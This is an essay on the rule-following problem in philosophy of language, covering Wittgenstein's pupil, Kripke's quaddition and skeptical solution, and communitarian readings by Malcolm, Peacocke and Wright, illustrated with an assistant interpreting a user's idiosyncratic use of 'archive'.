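# Rule-following, shared usage and how to read a person's instructions

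## The rule-following problem and the question it raises about instructions

The rule-following problem in the philosophy of language is the difficulty of saying what makes it true that a person follows one rule, or means one thing by a word, when their past behaviour fits many rules or meanings. The original version is in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and the best-known version is in the American philosopher Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). On the view Kripke found in Wittgenstein, nothing about a single person settles what that person means, and talk of meaning makes sense only in relation to how a community uses words. This seems as if it should matter to anyone who has to carry out another person's instructions.

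Suppose a user tells an AI assistant to "archive" some old files. Most people who say this want the files stored where someone could still find them, but this user has always meant "delete for good". Nobody ever corrected the habit, because earlier helpers knew the user well and deleted the files, and the user was satisfied. The new assistant knows the ordinary sense of the word but may not know the history. If it stores the files, as nearly everyone else would have wanted, this user will be annoyed to find them still there. If it deletes them, it does what this user wanted, but almost no other user would forgive it for doing the same.

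That description includes the seemingly harmless claim that the user has always *meant* "delete for good". The rule-following problem concerns claims of this kind.

### Wittgenstein's pupil

Wittgenstein's central example is about an order. A teacher has trained a pupil to write out series of numbers on orders of the form "+n" and has tested him up to 1000. When the teacher has him continue "+2" past 1000, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, and the pupil says he thought this was how he was meant to do it, or points to the series and says he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because what he is doing fits all of them. Wittgenstein suggests that perhaps this person naturally understands the order as other people would understand an order to add 2 until they reach 1000, then 4 until they reach 2000, with the step growing by 2 again at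 each further thousand.

The teacher will want to reply that the right step is the one that accords with the order as he meant it. But he wasn't thinking of 1868 coming after 1866, or 100036 after 100034, when he gave the order, so it is unclear in what sense he meant the pupil to write those numbers. He may say that he meant the pupil to write the next but one number after every number, and that all the steps follow from this. But this is only another sentence, and what follows from it at any given stage is what is in dispute. Wittgenstein does let the teacher say he already knew that 1002 comes after 1000, if he means something like "if someone had asked me, I would have said 1002".

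Section 201 of the book presents the difficulty as a paradox: "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because an ingenious enough interpreter can make any course of action accord with the rule. The interpreter can also make any course of action conflict with the rule, so there is neither accord nor conflict.

Wittgenstein goes on at once to say that a misunderstanding lies behind this, and that there must be a way of grasping a rule "which is not an interpretation". How much weight those lines should carry is an old quarrel. Claudine Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* (2024), recalls that the first readers of Kripke's book almost unanimously rejected it as an account of Wittgenstein, many of them because they thought he wanted to dissolve the paradox and Kripke had him trying to solve it. A second wave of philosophers left Wittgenstein to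 one side and took up the problem for its own sake. Kripke had made no great claims for his accuracy. He offered "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke", and *Kripke against Kripkenstein* quotes his explicit statement that he was not speaking for himself. (Hence "Kripkenstein", the nickname for the imaginary philosopher who holds the views in the book. Verheggen herself just writes "Kripke".)

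### Quaddition

Kripke puts the reader in the pupil's place. Suppose every sum you have ever done involved numbers below 57. You have done only finitely many sums, so there must be some such limit, and 57 keeps the example small. Someone now asks you for 68 + 57. You work it out and say 125.

A skeptic objects. Perhaps, the skeptic says, the function you used to mean by "+" was never addition. Perhaps it was quaddition, which Kripke writes with the sign ⊕ and defines as follows:

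x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Both functions give 22 for 12 and 10, and they agree on every other sum you have done. For 68 and 57, addition gives 125 but quaddition gives 5, because neither number is less than 57. So if you meant quaddition by "+" and want to keep using the sign as you always have, you ought to answer 5.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the answer "125" has to be right in two ways. It has to be the sum of 68 and 57, which everyone grants, and it has to be the answer that your use of "+" calls for, which depends on what you mean by the sign. The skeptic questions only the second. Kripke agrees that the quaddition story is wild and no doubt false. But he argues that if it is false, some fact about your past must make it false, and he asks which fact that is.

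The problem also arises outside arithmetic. Kripke invents the word "tabair", which means a chair found at the base of the Eiffel Tower or a table found anywhere else. If you have never applied the word "table" to anything under the Eiffel Tower, all your past uses fit both meanings. The same is true of "archive". Every file the user has had "archived" dates from before today, so the record fits both "delete for good" and "delete for good if the file dates from before today, and otherwise put in storage". *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies this argument to language models, on the grounds that their training supplies only a finite stock of past uses.

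Kripke's problem would arise even without the user's odd habit. Someone who has always used "archive" for storage has also left only a finite record of uses, and the skeptic can just as easily construct a rival interpretation that fits it.

### Why memory, definitions and further rules do not help

The skeptic grants you a perfect memory but still rejects the natural reply that you remember what you meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) stresses that Kripke lets you survey every fact about your mind and behaviour that could bear on what you meant. If you still can't find the deciding fact, the skeptic concludes that there isn't one, and so there was nothing for you to remember. In *Man as the Measure*, a review of Kripke's book, David Pears wondered whether Robinson Crusoe, talking to himself for years, might have let his vocabulary slip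 without noticing. The skeptic's worry is stranger, because Crusoe's words could only have slipped if they had an earlier meaning, and the skeptic concludes that no fact gave them one.

Kripke has the skeptic question only what you meant in the past, because the skeptic could hardly talk to you while doubting what you both mean now. But today's meanings will be past meanings tomorrow, so if no fact settled what you meant in the past, none settles what you mean now.

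The problem is usually read as one about which facts exist, and the talk of what you can and cannot justify as a way of dramatising it. Hannah Ginsborg, whose chapter Verheggen summarises, thinks the problem starts with knowledge. On her reading, the skeptic challenges you to show that "125" is the right way to go on from your earlier answers, and someone who does not know how to go on does not understand the sign. This allows a reply to the skeptic that the usual reading does not, since you might know how to go on from your earlier uses without first knowing what you meant by them.

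Appealing to a definition doesn't answer the skeptic. You never thought about 68 + 57 in particular, but you surely learned a general procedure. To add x and y, you count out x marbles in one heap and y in another, push the heaps together, and count the lot. The skeptic now asks what you meant by "count". Perhaps you meant "quount", which is the same as counting except when someone has made the heap by joining two others, one of them with 57 or more marbles, in which case the result is 5. Every heap you have ever counted fits both words. If you define "count", the skeptic will reinterpret the words of that definition in the same way. If you stop somewhere and insist that *this* rule has only one reading, you have to explain what rules out the others, which is what the skeptic asked for in the first place. Wittgenstein had written that an interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it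 interprets".

This result seems odd in the case of the files, because if the user says "by 'archive' I mean delete for good", any sensible assistant will know what to do. The definition fails only if someone is willing to reinterpret "delete" and "for good" as well. So a definition can clear up a misunderstanding between two people without helping to explain what makes words mean anything.

Kripke's skeptic goes through about ten candidates for the missing fact. They include a mental image, a distinctive inner feeling, and the greater simplicity of addition as a hypothesis. Another candidate is that meaning addition is a basic state of mind that nobody can explain in other terms. Kripke admits that this last reply may be irrefutable, but he calls it desperate because it doesn't explain how a state of a finite mind could already contain the right answers to infinitely many sums.

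### The two demands

A successful answer must meet two demands, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Constitution Demand and the Normativity Demand. First, it must identify the fact that makes it true that you meant addition and not quaddition. Second, that fact must determine which uses of the sign are correct in cases you never considered, and so "show how I am justified" in saying 125.

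The demands are closely linked, since a word that nobody could misapply would have no meaning. Still, an account can meet one without meeting the other. A theorist might find something about a speaker that correlates with meaning addition, such as a pattern of brain activity, but be unable to say why that pattern makes 125 the right answer and 5 a mistake.

Philosophers disagree about how strong the Normativity Demand is. Nearly everyone accepts a weak version, which says that if "green" means green, then it applies correctly to green things and incorrectly to the rest. Kripke seems to want more when he writes that the relation of meaning to future action "is normative, not descriptive". Some philosophers take this to say that meanings impose obligations on speakers, and others deny that they impose any. Even the weak version is a problem for the most popular candidate, the speaker's dispositions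 (how the speaker would respond if asked).

A person's dispositions are finite, so they fit both addition and a function that differs from addition only for numbers too big for that person to handle. The dispositions therefore don't settle which of the two the person means. They also include tendencies to make mistakes, and they describe what the person would say without showing what the person ought to say.

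Ted Sider's handout *Kripke on Wittgenstein* reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that no facts about me determine that my "+" means addition rather than quaddition. The second is that if no facts about me determine this, then it is not true that I mean addition. It follows that it is not true that I mean addition. Kripke calls that conclusion "insane and intolerable". In his positive proposal, the skeptical solution, he accepts that there are no such facts and refers to a community to explain when people are entitled to say what someone means.

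### Shared meaning, speaker's meaning and idiolect

"What the user means by 'archive'" can refer to several things. One is the word's *shared meaning*, which is its meaning in the usage of a community and roughly what a good dictionary records. For "archive", that is storage. Dictionaries and speakers can diverge, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Idiolects* gives the example of "livid", which some dictionaries define as pale or bluish, although most English speakers lean towards thinking it means red.

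*Speaker's meaning* is what a person intends to convey by an utterance on an occasion. Here, the user means that the assistant should delete these files for good. Speaker's meaning often differs from shared meaning even when everyone uses words in their ordinary senses. In an example that *Kripke on Donnellan* discusses, someone says "The cops are around the corner" and means that it is time to run. The speaker relies on the ordinary sense of the words to convey the further message. The user with the files, however, uses "archive" to mean "delete", so the assistant could not work out the request from the word's ordinary sense.

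An *idiolect* is one person's language, as described by that person's own usage. In this user's idiolect, "archive" means "delete for good". A conventional speaker who wants the files gone might also say "archive", but by a slip of the tongue. Both speakers mean the same thing, but only the first has an unusual idiolect and will use the word that way again next week. Some philosophers doubt that there are idiolects in the strict sense, which would owe nothing to the wider community. They use the term for a person's partial grasp of a common language or departures from it. On their view, the user speaks English with a quirk, while on the rival view the user has a private vocabulary that mostly overlaps with other people's.

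An idiolect may well have standards of its own. Someone who used "apple" for both apples and pears would still misuse the word, by their own standard, if they applied it to a plum. Our user could make the same kind of mistake, for instance by reporting that some files are "archived" when they are only hidden. But PhilPapers' *Kripkenstein on Meaning* presents the skeptic's whole challenge as one about what gives an expression its meaning in a speaker's idiolect. If the skeptic wins that argument, the idiolect loses its standards along with its meanings.

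### Three questions

*Communitarianism, Interpersonalism, and Individualism in Kripke's "Skeptical Solution"* (2024) separates two of the issues that discussions of whether language is social tend to run together. One is how much social interaction it takes to make someone a language-user at all, and the other is how much agreement in meanings a language must involve. On either issue a philosopher can be an individualist, a communitarian, or an "interpersonalist", who thinks that dealings with some other people are necessary but that membership of a community with common ways of speaking is not. A philosopher can also take different positions on the two issues. Donald Davidson, for example, held that a speaker needs other people but does not need to mean what they mean. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes the claim that language has to take place in a social setting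 from the stronger claim that each person's words have the meanings they have in the common language. According to Verheggen, in *Meaning and Practice*, commentators who thought Wittgenstein's practices must be social have regularly assumed that they must also be communitarian, which she regards as a further step.

In the files example, the question of *what makes meaning possible* is whether the user could mean anything by "archive" without ever having dealt with other speakers. The question of *how far speakers must agree in meanings* is whether someone can really mean deletion by "archive" when the people around them use it for storage, or is just wrong about an English word.

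Unlike these two questions, the assistant's question is which meaning a listener should assign to an order it has just received. It concerns one utterance by one person, and the listener has to answer it from whatever evidence there is, usually before acting. Wittgenstein describes a small case of this in passing. Someone writes down a sign we have never seen, and we say that if they mean x² by it, they get this value for y, and if they mean 2x, they get that one. We know what each reading would require, but we still have to find out which one the writer meant. The assistant is in the same position, with the complication that it has seen the word "archive" many times and already has a reading in mind. It would take a separate argument to show that a theory about what makes meaning possible can settle whether the assistant should keep that reading.

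## Kripke's skeptical solution

Kripke describes two ways of answering the skeptic. In a *straight* solution, one shows that the skeptic was wrong by producing the missing fact. In a *skeptical* solution, one concedes that the fact doesn't exist, but denies that people ever needed it to talk as they do about what they and others mean. Kripke thinks Wittgenstein's solution was skeptical.

The phrase "skeptical solution" comes from David Hume. Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, points out that Hume called Section V of his first *Enquiry* the "Sceptical Solution" of doubts he had raised in Section IV. Bread has always nourished us, and we expect the next loaf to nourish us too. Hume looked for the reasoning that takes us from the past loaves to the next one and found none. His solution was that habit produces the expectation. This explained how people manage without the reasoning,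 and he did not advise them to stop expecting bread to nourish them.

Kripke also borrows Hume's treatment of causes. According to Hume, when one billiard ball strikes another, nothing in the two events by themselves makes the first the cause of the second. We can speak of a cause only because events like the second regularly follow events like the first. Kripke calls this the impossibility of "private causation" and treats speakers in much the same way. Nothing about Jones, considered by himself, makes it true that he means addition, but we can still say something about him when we consider him among other people.

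### From truth conditions to assertibility conditions

Kripke wants to replace the view that a sentence gets its meaning from the circumstances that would make it true. On that view, someone understands "the cat is on the mat" if they know that it is true exactly when a certain cat is on a certain mat. If "Jones means addition by '+'" works in the same way, some circumstance has to make it true, and the skeptic has argued that none does.

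So Kripke, speaking for Wittgenstein, asks two other questions about the sentence. When are people entitled to assert it? And how is the practice of asserting it in those circumstances useful to them? The answer to the first question gives the sentence's assertibility conditions.

On Miller's (2020) reading in *What is the Sceptical Solution?*, a sentence's assertibility conditions are the circumstances in which participants in a practice are disposed to assert it, and the practice's usefulness justifies it. This differs from the ordinary way of justifying an assertion, in which someone who sees water running down a window is entitled to say that it is raining because the water is evidence of rain, and rain would make the sentence true. Miller points out that Kripke can't have this kind of justification in mind, because there can be no evidence that a sentence's truth condition holds if the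 sentence has no truth condition.

Kripke means this to apply to every sentence, including the one about the cat. He allows us to say that it is true, or even a fact, that Jones means addition. On the theory of truth he finds in Wittgenstein, saying so only repeats the claim that Jones means addition.

### Confidence and agreement

According to Kripke, Jones is entitled to say "I mean addition by 'plus'" when he feels confident that he can answer new sums correctly. He is also entitled to call "125" the correct answer to 68 + 57 simply because he is inclined to give that answer. Both entitlements are provisional because other people may correct him.

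Smith may say that Jones means addition if Jones's answers agree with those Smith is inclined to give. Kripke asks for agreement "in enough cases, especially the simple ones", and for wrong answers that look like attempts at the same procedure. If Jones answers 115, Smith can see that Jones forgot to carry, and will say that he was adding and slipped. If Jones answers 5, and keeps giving answers of that sort, Smith will stop saying that he means addition. A teacher applies much the same test to a child.

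Smith judges Jones by his own inclinations, which are no better founded than Jones's, without taking a poll or looking anything up. The community matters because anyone can judge others in this way, including Jones when he judges Smith, and because people's inclinations happen to agree. Kripke treats this agreement as a brute fact. He can't explain it by saying everyone has grasped the same rule, since the skeptic would ask what makes it that rule and not another.

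Once others have judged that Jones has mastered a rule, Kripke says, they may for certain rules accept his sincere word that he is following it on a particular occasion, without testing him again. His word has this authority because other people first checked his mastery in other ways.

To show how this is useful, Kripke takes Wittgenstein's example of a customer who hands a grocer a slip marked "five red apples". The grocer recites the numerals up to five and hands over an apple at each one. If the customer then buys one thing for 68 cents and another for 57, he relies on the grocer to get the same total he would. When he says that the grocer can add, he tells others that they can rely on the grocer too. When people deny that someone can add, they warn each other not to deal with that person in this way. Miller similarly says that one should be careful about lending money to a man who means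 quaddition.

### Turning the conditional around

Most people would accept that if Jones means addition by "+", he will answer "125" when asked for 68 + 57. They naturally take this to mean that Jones is in a state of mind that produces the answer, or at least guarantees it. The skeptic has argued that there is no such state.

Kripke keeps the conditional but starts from its other end. If Jones does *not* answer "125", other people can't say that he means addition. The two versions are logically equivalent, so Kripke hasn't withdrawn anything that the ordinary speaker asserts. But the second version directs attention to something that others can observe, and to what they may say once they have observed it. Nobody has to look inside Jones for the source of his answers. (Both versions are too simple as they stand, as Kripke notes, because a tired or careless adder may get the sum wrong. That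 is why Smith's test allows for mistakes.)

The reversal has a parallel in Hume, for whom we say that fire causes heat because the two always go together, and causation does not explain why they do. Likewise, on the view Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein, we say that we have all grasped the concept of addition because we give the same answers to sums, and our grasp of the concept does not explain why we agree. Kripke adds that he is suspicious of philosophical positions that reverse things in this way.

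This is also how the solution meets the demand that meaning settle what a speaker *ought* to say. If Jones wants to tell the truth and means addition by "+", he ought to answer "125". Miller thinks a defender of the skeptical solution can say this as readily as anyone else, without first finding a state of Jones that determines what he ought to answer.

### The majority does not define the right answer

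On page 111 of his book, Kripke warns readers not to confuse Wittgenstein's theory with one on which the value of the function we mean by "plus" is, "by definition", whatever nearly everyone in the linguistic community would answer. On that theory, "125" would be right because it is what most people would say. Such a theory would state truth conditions, so it would be a straight solution. It would also repeat the dispositional theory, with a whole community in place of the single speaker, and would be "open to at least some of the same criticisms".

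A community's dispositions are finite too, so they can't single out addition any more than one person's can. People can also make the same mistake. If most people forgot to carry when they added two ten-digit numbers, defining the right answer by the community's dispositions would count their mistake as correct.

Kripke says in a footnote late in the book that if a whole community agrees on an answer and persists in it, nobody can correct it. He is describing who can correct whom, not what makes an answer correct.

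Miller finds the misreading in several well-known philosophers. Verheggen wrote in 2016 that on Kripke's account a speaker's community determines what her words mean. Davidson took Kripke to require that speakers mean what others mean by the same words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy could lead readers to the same mistake, because it states that, for a speaker in a community, "green" applies to a thing exactly when other people are inclined to call that thing green. Kripke holds something close to this about when people are entitled to *say* that "green" applies, but he rejects it as a theory of what it takes for "green" to apply.

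The difference matters when a user says "archive" and means "delete for good". On the rejected theory, the community's dispositions determine what a person's words mean, so this user has used the word wrongly. Kripke's theory is about when other people are entitled to say that the user means one thing or another, so it doesn't automatically imply that the user is wrong.

### Crusoe

Kripke says that the assertibility conditions of sentences about meaning refer to a community, and that they do not apply to "a single person considered in isolation". Miller spells out the reasoning. If we consider Jones alone, only his confidence about how to go on entitles anyone to say "Jones means addition". But that confidence also entitles them to say "it seems to Jones that he means addition". The two sentences then have the same assertibility conditions, so there is no room for Jones to be wrong, and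 a word that nobody could misapply has no meaning. If we also consider Smith, Jones can feel confident while his answers clash with Smith's, so the two sentences have different assertibility conditions.

Kripke allows that Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, can be said to follow rules, though many readers took him to deny it. If we think of Crusoe as following rules, Kripke writes, we are "taking him into our community" and applying our own tests to him. A physically isolated person can pass these tests, but we need some way of comparing him with ourselves before we can say that he follows rules. We can't say it of a person considered in isolation, without comparing him with anyone.

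Philosophers have attacked this position from both sides. Martin Kusch's 2002 book chapter *Normativity and Community* calls it incoherent. Kusch argues that we find out whether one of us is following a rule by talking to that person, and that our central test is whether they can explain themselves. Nobody has ever talked to a Crusoe who has been alone since birth, so he fails if we apply our own tests to him. At most he *acts in accordance with* a rule, like a tourist who can't read the signs in the London Underground but happens to stand on the right of the escalator. The argument is weaker against the familiar Crusoe, who grew up among other people and could explain himself to anyone who landed.

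Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, two British interpreters of Wittgenstein, thought Kripke asked too much of Crusoe. They saw no reason for Crusoe's rules to be the same as ours, since he might invent new ones and play new games. To understand his rules, we would have to see what counts as following them correctly in his practice, which is different from checking whether his responses agree with ours.

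### Someone whose use is regular but different

Baker and Hacker's complaint raises the question of what a community may say about a member who uses a word in a perfectly regular way that differs from the community's own.

Kripke says little about people whose usage diverges from ours. In his account, if Jones's answers keep diverging from Smith's, Smith will judge that Jones doesn't mean addition. Sometimes Smith can bring Jones's answers into line with his own by interpreting Jones's word differently. More often he can't, and he will then tend to conclude that Jones isn't following any rule. Kripke adds that an "incorrigible deviant in enough respects" can't take part in the life of the community. He also imagines beings who all agree in giving quus-like answers, but says only that they would share "another form of life".

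So the text allows for an unusual speaker who means something else, provided Smith can find an interpretation that works. But Kripke doesn't give the assertibility conditions for "Jones means quaddition by '+'".

Miller supplies them, and admits that this goes beyond the text. He starts from an objection by the Canadian philosopher Barry Stroud. If we know only that Jones uses "+" and "×" as everyone else does, we aren't entitled to say that he means *plus* by the first and *times* by the second, because the same fact holds of both signs. Miller responds by comparing Jones's answers with the answers people give when they are disposed to assert "'+' means addition". Those people answer 68 + 57 with 125, but would answer 3876 if they were disposed to assert "'+' means times".

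The remedy also works for unusual speakers. Suppose Jones says that by "green" he means hexagonal. Others may agree with him if he uses "green" as they would use it if they were disposed to assert "'green' means hexagonal". A referee suggested a simpler version to Miller, in which Jones's use of "green" has to match other people's use of "hexagonal".

In the file example, the referee's version means that other people may say the user means "delete for good" by "archive" if the user calls files "archived" in the cases where those people would call them "deleted for good". The standard of comparison is still the community's usage, but of "deleted for good" rather than "archived". Miller concludes that, contrary to what Davidson and others supposed, the skeptical solution does not require people to mean the same thing by the same words.

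Miller's version still limits what a speaker can mean by a word to what the community could have meant by it. He thinks this is a very weak condition, since nobody could understand a speaker who failed it. Timothy Williamson raised a different worry with him, that the formula relies on what "hexagonal" means when other people say it, even though the skeptic has ruled out facts about meaning. Miller replied that we can hold fixed how people use the word "hexagonal", described purely as sounds people make in certain circumstances, without saying anything about what it means.

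### Does the solution refute itself?

Baker and Hacker called the skeptic's position "conceptual nihilism" and said that it refutes itself, because if nobody means anything, the skeptic doesn't either. Kripke would agree, and this is one of his reasons for rejecting that position. The American philosopher George Wilson distinguished two conclusions that are easy to confuse. Kripke accepts the first, that no fact of the kind the skeptic was looking for makes it true that a speaker means something, but not the second, that nobody means anything.

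A stronger objection appears in Boghossian's *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989), among other places, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a recent version. Kripke says that people are entitled to assert "Jones means addition" when Jones's answers agree with theirs. The skeptic can ask why this is the condition, rather than agreement up to the end of next year and *disagreement* after that. People's use of the sentence so far fits both. If some fact settles which condition is right, then there are facts about the correct use of at least one sentence, which the skeptic's argument was supposed to rule out. If no fact settles it, Kripke hasn't told us when anyone is entitled to say anything.

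Stroud had a related complaint, that a sentence without truth conditions gives us nothing to assert. Miller thinks this begs the question by assuming that meaning must be a matter of truth conditions. Miller's own reading also offers some protection against the skeptic's question about next year. If assertibility conditions are only the circumstances in which people are in fact disposed to assert a sentence, Kripke is describing what people do rather than saying which uses of the sentence are correct, and the skeptic never denied that people have dispositions.

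This still leaves the question of how use can be correct or incorrect. Miller compares the skeptical solution to *quasi-realism*, a position Blackburn developed in ethics. A quasi-realist first treats "torture is wrong" as expressing an attitude, then tries to justify calling it true by explaining how attitudes can be better or worse. Similarly, "Jones means addition" would first be a way of accepting Jones into the community and expressing trust in his sums, and a notion of truth for such remarks would come later.

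Miller then points out that the comparison fails because the quasi-realist in ethics has some standards to start from, such as the idea of an admirable moral sensibility. Someone who takes the same approach to meaning has none, since the skeptic has called all standards of correct use into question. Miller says such a person seems to be trying "to conjure something out of nothing". I don't see how describing dispositions in more detail could answer this.

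Wilson argues that there are facts about meaning after all. On his reading, the skeptic has refuted only the idea that a speaker first fixes a standard for a word, which then determines every later use. What we mean by a word "gets settled only over the course of time". This would remove the contradiction, although Miller has argued elsewhere that the skeptic's challenge also applies to Wilson's facts.

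Ali Hossein Khani's chapter *Kripke's Wittgenstein: The Meaning Sceptic* asks whether the skeptical solution leaves ordinary talk of meaning unchanged, as Kripke promised. People ordinarily think they answer "125" because of what they mean by "+". In Kripke's account, they have only inclinations to make certain sounds, and it is luck that other people have similar ones. A parrot can also be inclined to make the right sounds, and the same people may have trained both the parrot and a child. Hossein Khani thinks Wittgenstein saw a deep difference between the two that the skeptical solution cannot explain.

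### Does it show that one person is not enough?

In *A Sceptical Guide to Meaning and Rules* (2006), Kusch responds to the critics one by one and argues that none of their objections is decisive. He thinks many rest on misunderstandings and others lose their force once one refines Kripke's position. He divides what seems to be Kripke's own argument against private rule-following into three steps. The first is to show that our usual picture of meaning, on which what a speaker has in mind determines the right uses in advance, is unsatisfactory. The second is to replace truth conditions with assertibility conditions. The third is to show that the assertibility conditions "we actually have" rule out a private rule-follower.

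The third step relies on an observation about how people talk, and it faces two well-known objections. Warren Goldfarb, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein on Rules* (1985), objected that the assertibility conditions merely describe our practice. Kripke can answer that he never meant them to do more. He quotes Wittgenstein's advice to look and not think, and he leaves the justifying to his second question, about what the practice is good for. This answer is fair as a defense of our ordinary talk about meaning, but it is weaker as support for the claim that a solitary speaker *couldn't* mean anything. A description of our practice can show that we compare people with each other when we say what they mean, but not that every possible practice would have to do so.

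Boghossian doubts that the description is even accurate. We seem to be entitled to say that Jones means addition if he has given the sum as his answer to most of the addition problems he has met so far. This assertibility condition is a plausible account of how we judge what Jones means, and it mentions nobody else.

The best reply is that although Boghossian's condition doesn't mention Smith, someone has to work out the sum, as Smith does, before anyone can apply it. Smith can't compare Jones's answers with the sum itself. He has to work it out, and then he is comparing Jones's answers with his own, as Kripke said.

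I think this reply succeeds within its limits, but it involves only one other person. It doesn't show that Smith and Jones must belong to a group with common ways of speaking, or that they must ever have met. It also leaves open whether Jones could check himself by going back on Tuesday over the sums he did on Monday. Wright (1984) stresses that on Kripke's account the private speaker and the community are not in the same predicament. Critics such as Blackburn reply that for a whole community too, whatever seems right will be right by its own standards.

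### Meaning-talk as an aid to cooperation

Christopher Gauker, in *A New Skeptical Solution* (1995), accepts Kripke's strategy of explaining what talk of meaning is for without saying what meaning is, and denies that this strategy refutes itself. But he thinks Kripke did not explain either when people are justified in saying what someone means or what they gain by saying it.

Gauker's own proposal begins with a different idea of assertibility, which has nothing to do with evidence. Roughly, a sentence is assertible if asserting it helps people cooperate. Talk of meaning helps them do this by resolving conflicts between their assertions.

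The user says that last month's files were archived, and a colleague who has searched the storage drive says that they weren't. If a third person says "by 'archive' she means delete", that settles the argument, and the colleague can stop searching and check for a backup. On Gauker's account, the remark is assertible because it helps them in this way, and nobody has to check first whether the user's answers agree with the community's in enough cases.

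## Meaning as a shared practice, without skepticism

Kripke turns to the community only after granting the skeptic that no fact makes it true that Jones means addition. Other philosophers of the 1980s and 1990s also made meaning a communal matter, but without granting this. They hold that people really do follow rules and mean things by their words, and that the skeptic was looking for the wrong sort of fact, or looking at one person alone. They agree on little else, and differ most over whether everyone in a community could be wrong at once.

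### Agreement in action

People hardly ever quarrel over whether someone has followed a rule. Two people who measure the same stick normally agree on its length, and drivers who reach a signpost turn the way it points. Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher and friend of Wittgenstein's, argues in *Wittgenstein on Language and Rules* (1989) that without this "quiet agreement" there would be no rules. If drivers began to turn different ways at the same sign, it would no longer work as a signpost.

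Malcolm borrows an arithmetical case from Wittgenstein's lectures. Suppose people multiply numbers a thousand digits long, and beyond a certain point their results differ however often they check. Wittgenstein asked whether there would be a right result, and replied that this "has ceased to be a calculation". In Kripke's account, if Jones fails to agree with Smith, Smith is no longer entitled to say that Jones means addition. In Malcolm's case, agreement fails generally, and multiplication itself disappears.

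Malcolm wants to prevent the mistake of thinking that a rule already contains its applications, so that people who grasp it only have to read them off. Someone who follows "+2" has to produce the series, and people with the same training and equal intelligence could, and occasionally do, produce different ones. Malcolm finds it astonishing that human beings nearly always produce the same one, a fact that is easy to overlook because it is so familiar.

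Malcolm distinguishes this agreement, which lies in what people do, from agreement in opinion. Wittgenstein imagined a procedure in which several people look at an object, a color word occurs to each of them, and the object counts as red if "red" occurred to most. Nobody learned the colors that way. Each of us says "red" without consulting anyone, and our words match. This agreement is in the background of the practice, but nobody appeals to it when calling a flower red.

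So the majority doesn't decide whether the flower is red. Yet Malcolm also writes that following the rules for an expression is "nothing other than" using it as the many people who share the relevant activities ordinarily use it. These claims are compatible if common usage determines what "red" means and the flower's color determines whether the word is true of it. A whole community could then be wrong about a flower that everyone had seen in bad light, but it could hardly be wrong about what its own word means. Malcolm doesn't discuss this case. He says that the meaning of a word is independent of "any particular person", which is a weaker claim than saying it is independent of everybody.

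Malcolm says plainly that someone isolated from birth could not follow a rule. He relies on an example of Wittgenstein's in which one chimpanzee scratches a figure in the earth and a second scratches a row of them. Whatever went on in their minds, the first has not given a rule and the second is not following one. If we had watched one teach the other, with demonstrations, failed attempts, rewards and punishments, and the trained animal then continued a pattern it had never seen before, we would say that one writes down rules and the other follows them. A thrush that repeats a phrase and a caveman who draws a regular pattern on his wall both act regularly, but without this kind of teaching, and Malcolm denies that either is following a rule. He thinks a person who had always been alone could no more have a language than carry on a trade.

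The chimpanzee example shows that a history of teaching can turn a regularity into rule-following, but it doesn't show that teaching is necessary. Baker and Hacker, whom Malcolm was arguing against, held that a solitary person's regular practice might be enough.

### Being right and seeming right

Malcolm takes a more general argument from section 202 of the *Investigations*. It resembles Kripke's point about Jones considered alone. Someone who has never lived among people may make up a rule and try to follow it, but there would be no difference between following the rule and thinking that they were following it. In Wittgenstein's words from a later section, "whatever is going to seem right to me is right".

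The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke put this contrast at the center of his reading, in a reply to Gordon Baker at an Oxford colloquium in 1979. According to Peacocke, roughly, someone is following a rule, and doesn't just think so, if they go on in new cases as the members of a community do. If I call a new shade "green", I am following the rule for "green" if the others would call it that too; otherwise it only seems to me that I am.

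Peacocke doesn't require the community to be present, or even to exist. He allows that a lifelong castaway can be a rule-follower if he reacts to new examples as our own community would, or as some other conceivable community would. But we can easily conceive of a community whose members all answer "5" to 68 + 57, so a castaway who gives that answer passes the test, as would almost anyone else. Baker and Hacker objected that requiring only a conceivable community rules nothing out. The test can exclude people only if the community is real, and then the castaway may fail it.

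Peacocke himself noticed another difficulty. If other people's judgments help determine what a word means, it is unclear how someone could share their meaning and still try to correct those judgments. Suppose that everyone calls whales "fish", and a naturalist says that whales are not fish. She seems to be disagreeing with her neighbors about whales. But if the rule for "fish" depends on how they apply the word, her refusal to apply it as they do suggests that she has started using it with a different meaning. On this account, majority usage comes close to settling what is correct, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell a unanimous community that it was wrong.

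### Who corrects the community?

In *Wittgenstein on the Foundations of Mathematics* (1980), the British philosopher Crispin Wright applied the same argument to the community. He began with the natural idea that to understand a word is to grasp a pattern that already covers cases nobody has considered. A teacher can't pass on the pattern directly, because a pupil may misunderstand any explanation or set of samples, so the pupil has to make "an inspired guess". Each speaker then seems to have their own pattern, known from the inside, and to presume that other people's patterns are the same.

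Wright next argues that a private pattern could not guide anyone, because any use of a word that I make sincerely and attentively will seem to me to fit it. If I find myself hopelessly out of line with everyone else about a new case, I can't console myself that I am at least being faithful to my own pattern. The same should hold when I happen to agree with them, since their agreement doesn't turn my inclination into the recognition of a pattern.

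The community has no pattern to recognize either. Whatever uses it approves will seem to it to fit its understanding, just as my uses seemed to me to fit mine. The word "wrong" has a use for an individual because an individual can differ from other people. But Wright concludes that "for the community itself there is no authority, so no standard to meet". When the community reaches a verdict on a new case, he says, it goes neither right nor wrong but "just goes".

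On this view, a whole community can be neither right nor wrong. An individual's use of a word is correct if the others would assent to it, but nothing makes their assent correct. Wright therefore isn't defining the true answer as the majority's answer, which was the theory Kripke warned his readers against. In 1984, Wright restated the position as the claim that the community "ultimately fares no better" than the private speaker on objective meaning. He said he still accepted this position, at least as a promising framework for studying Wittgenstein.

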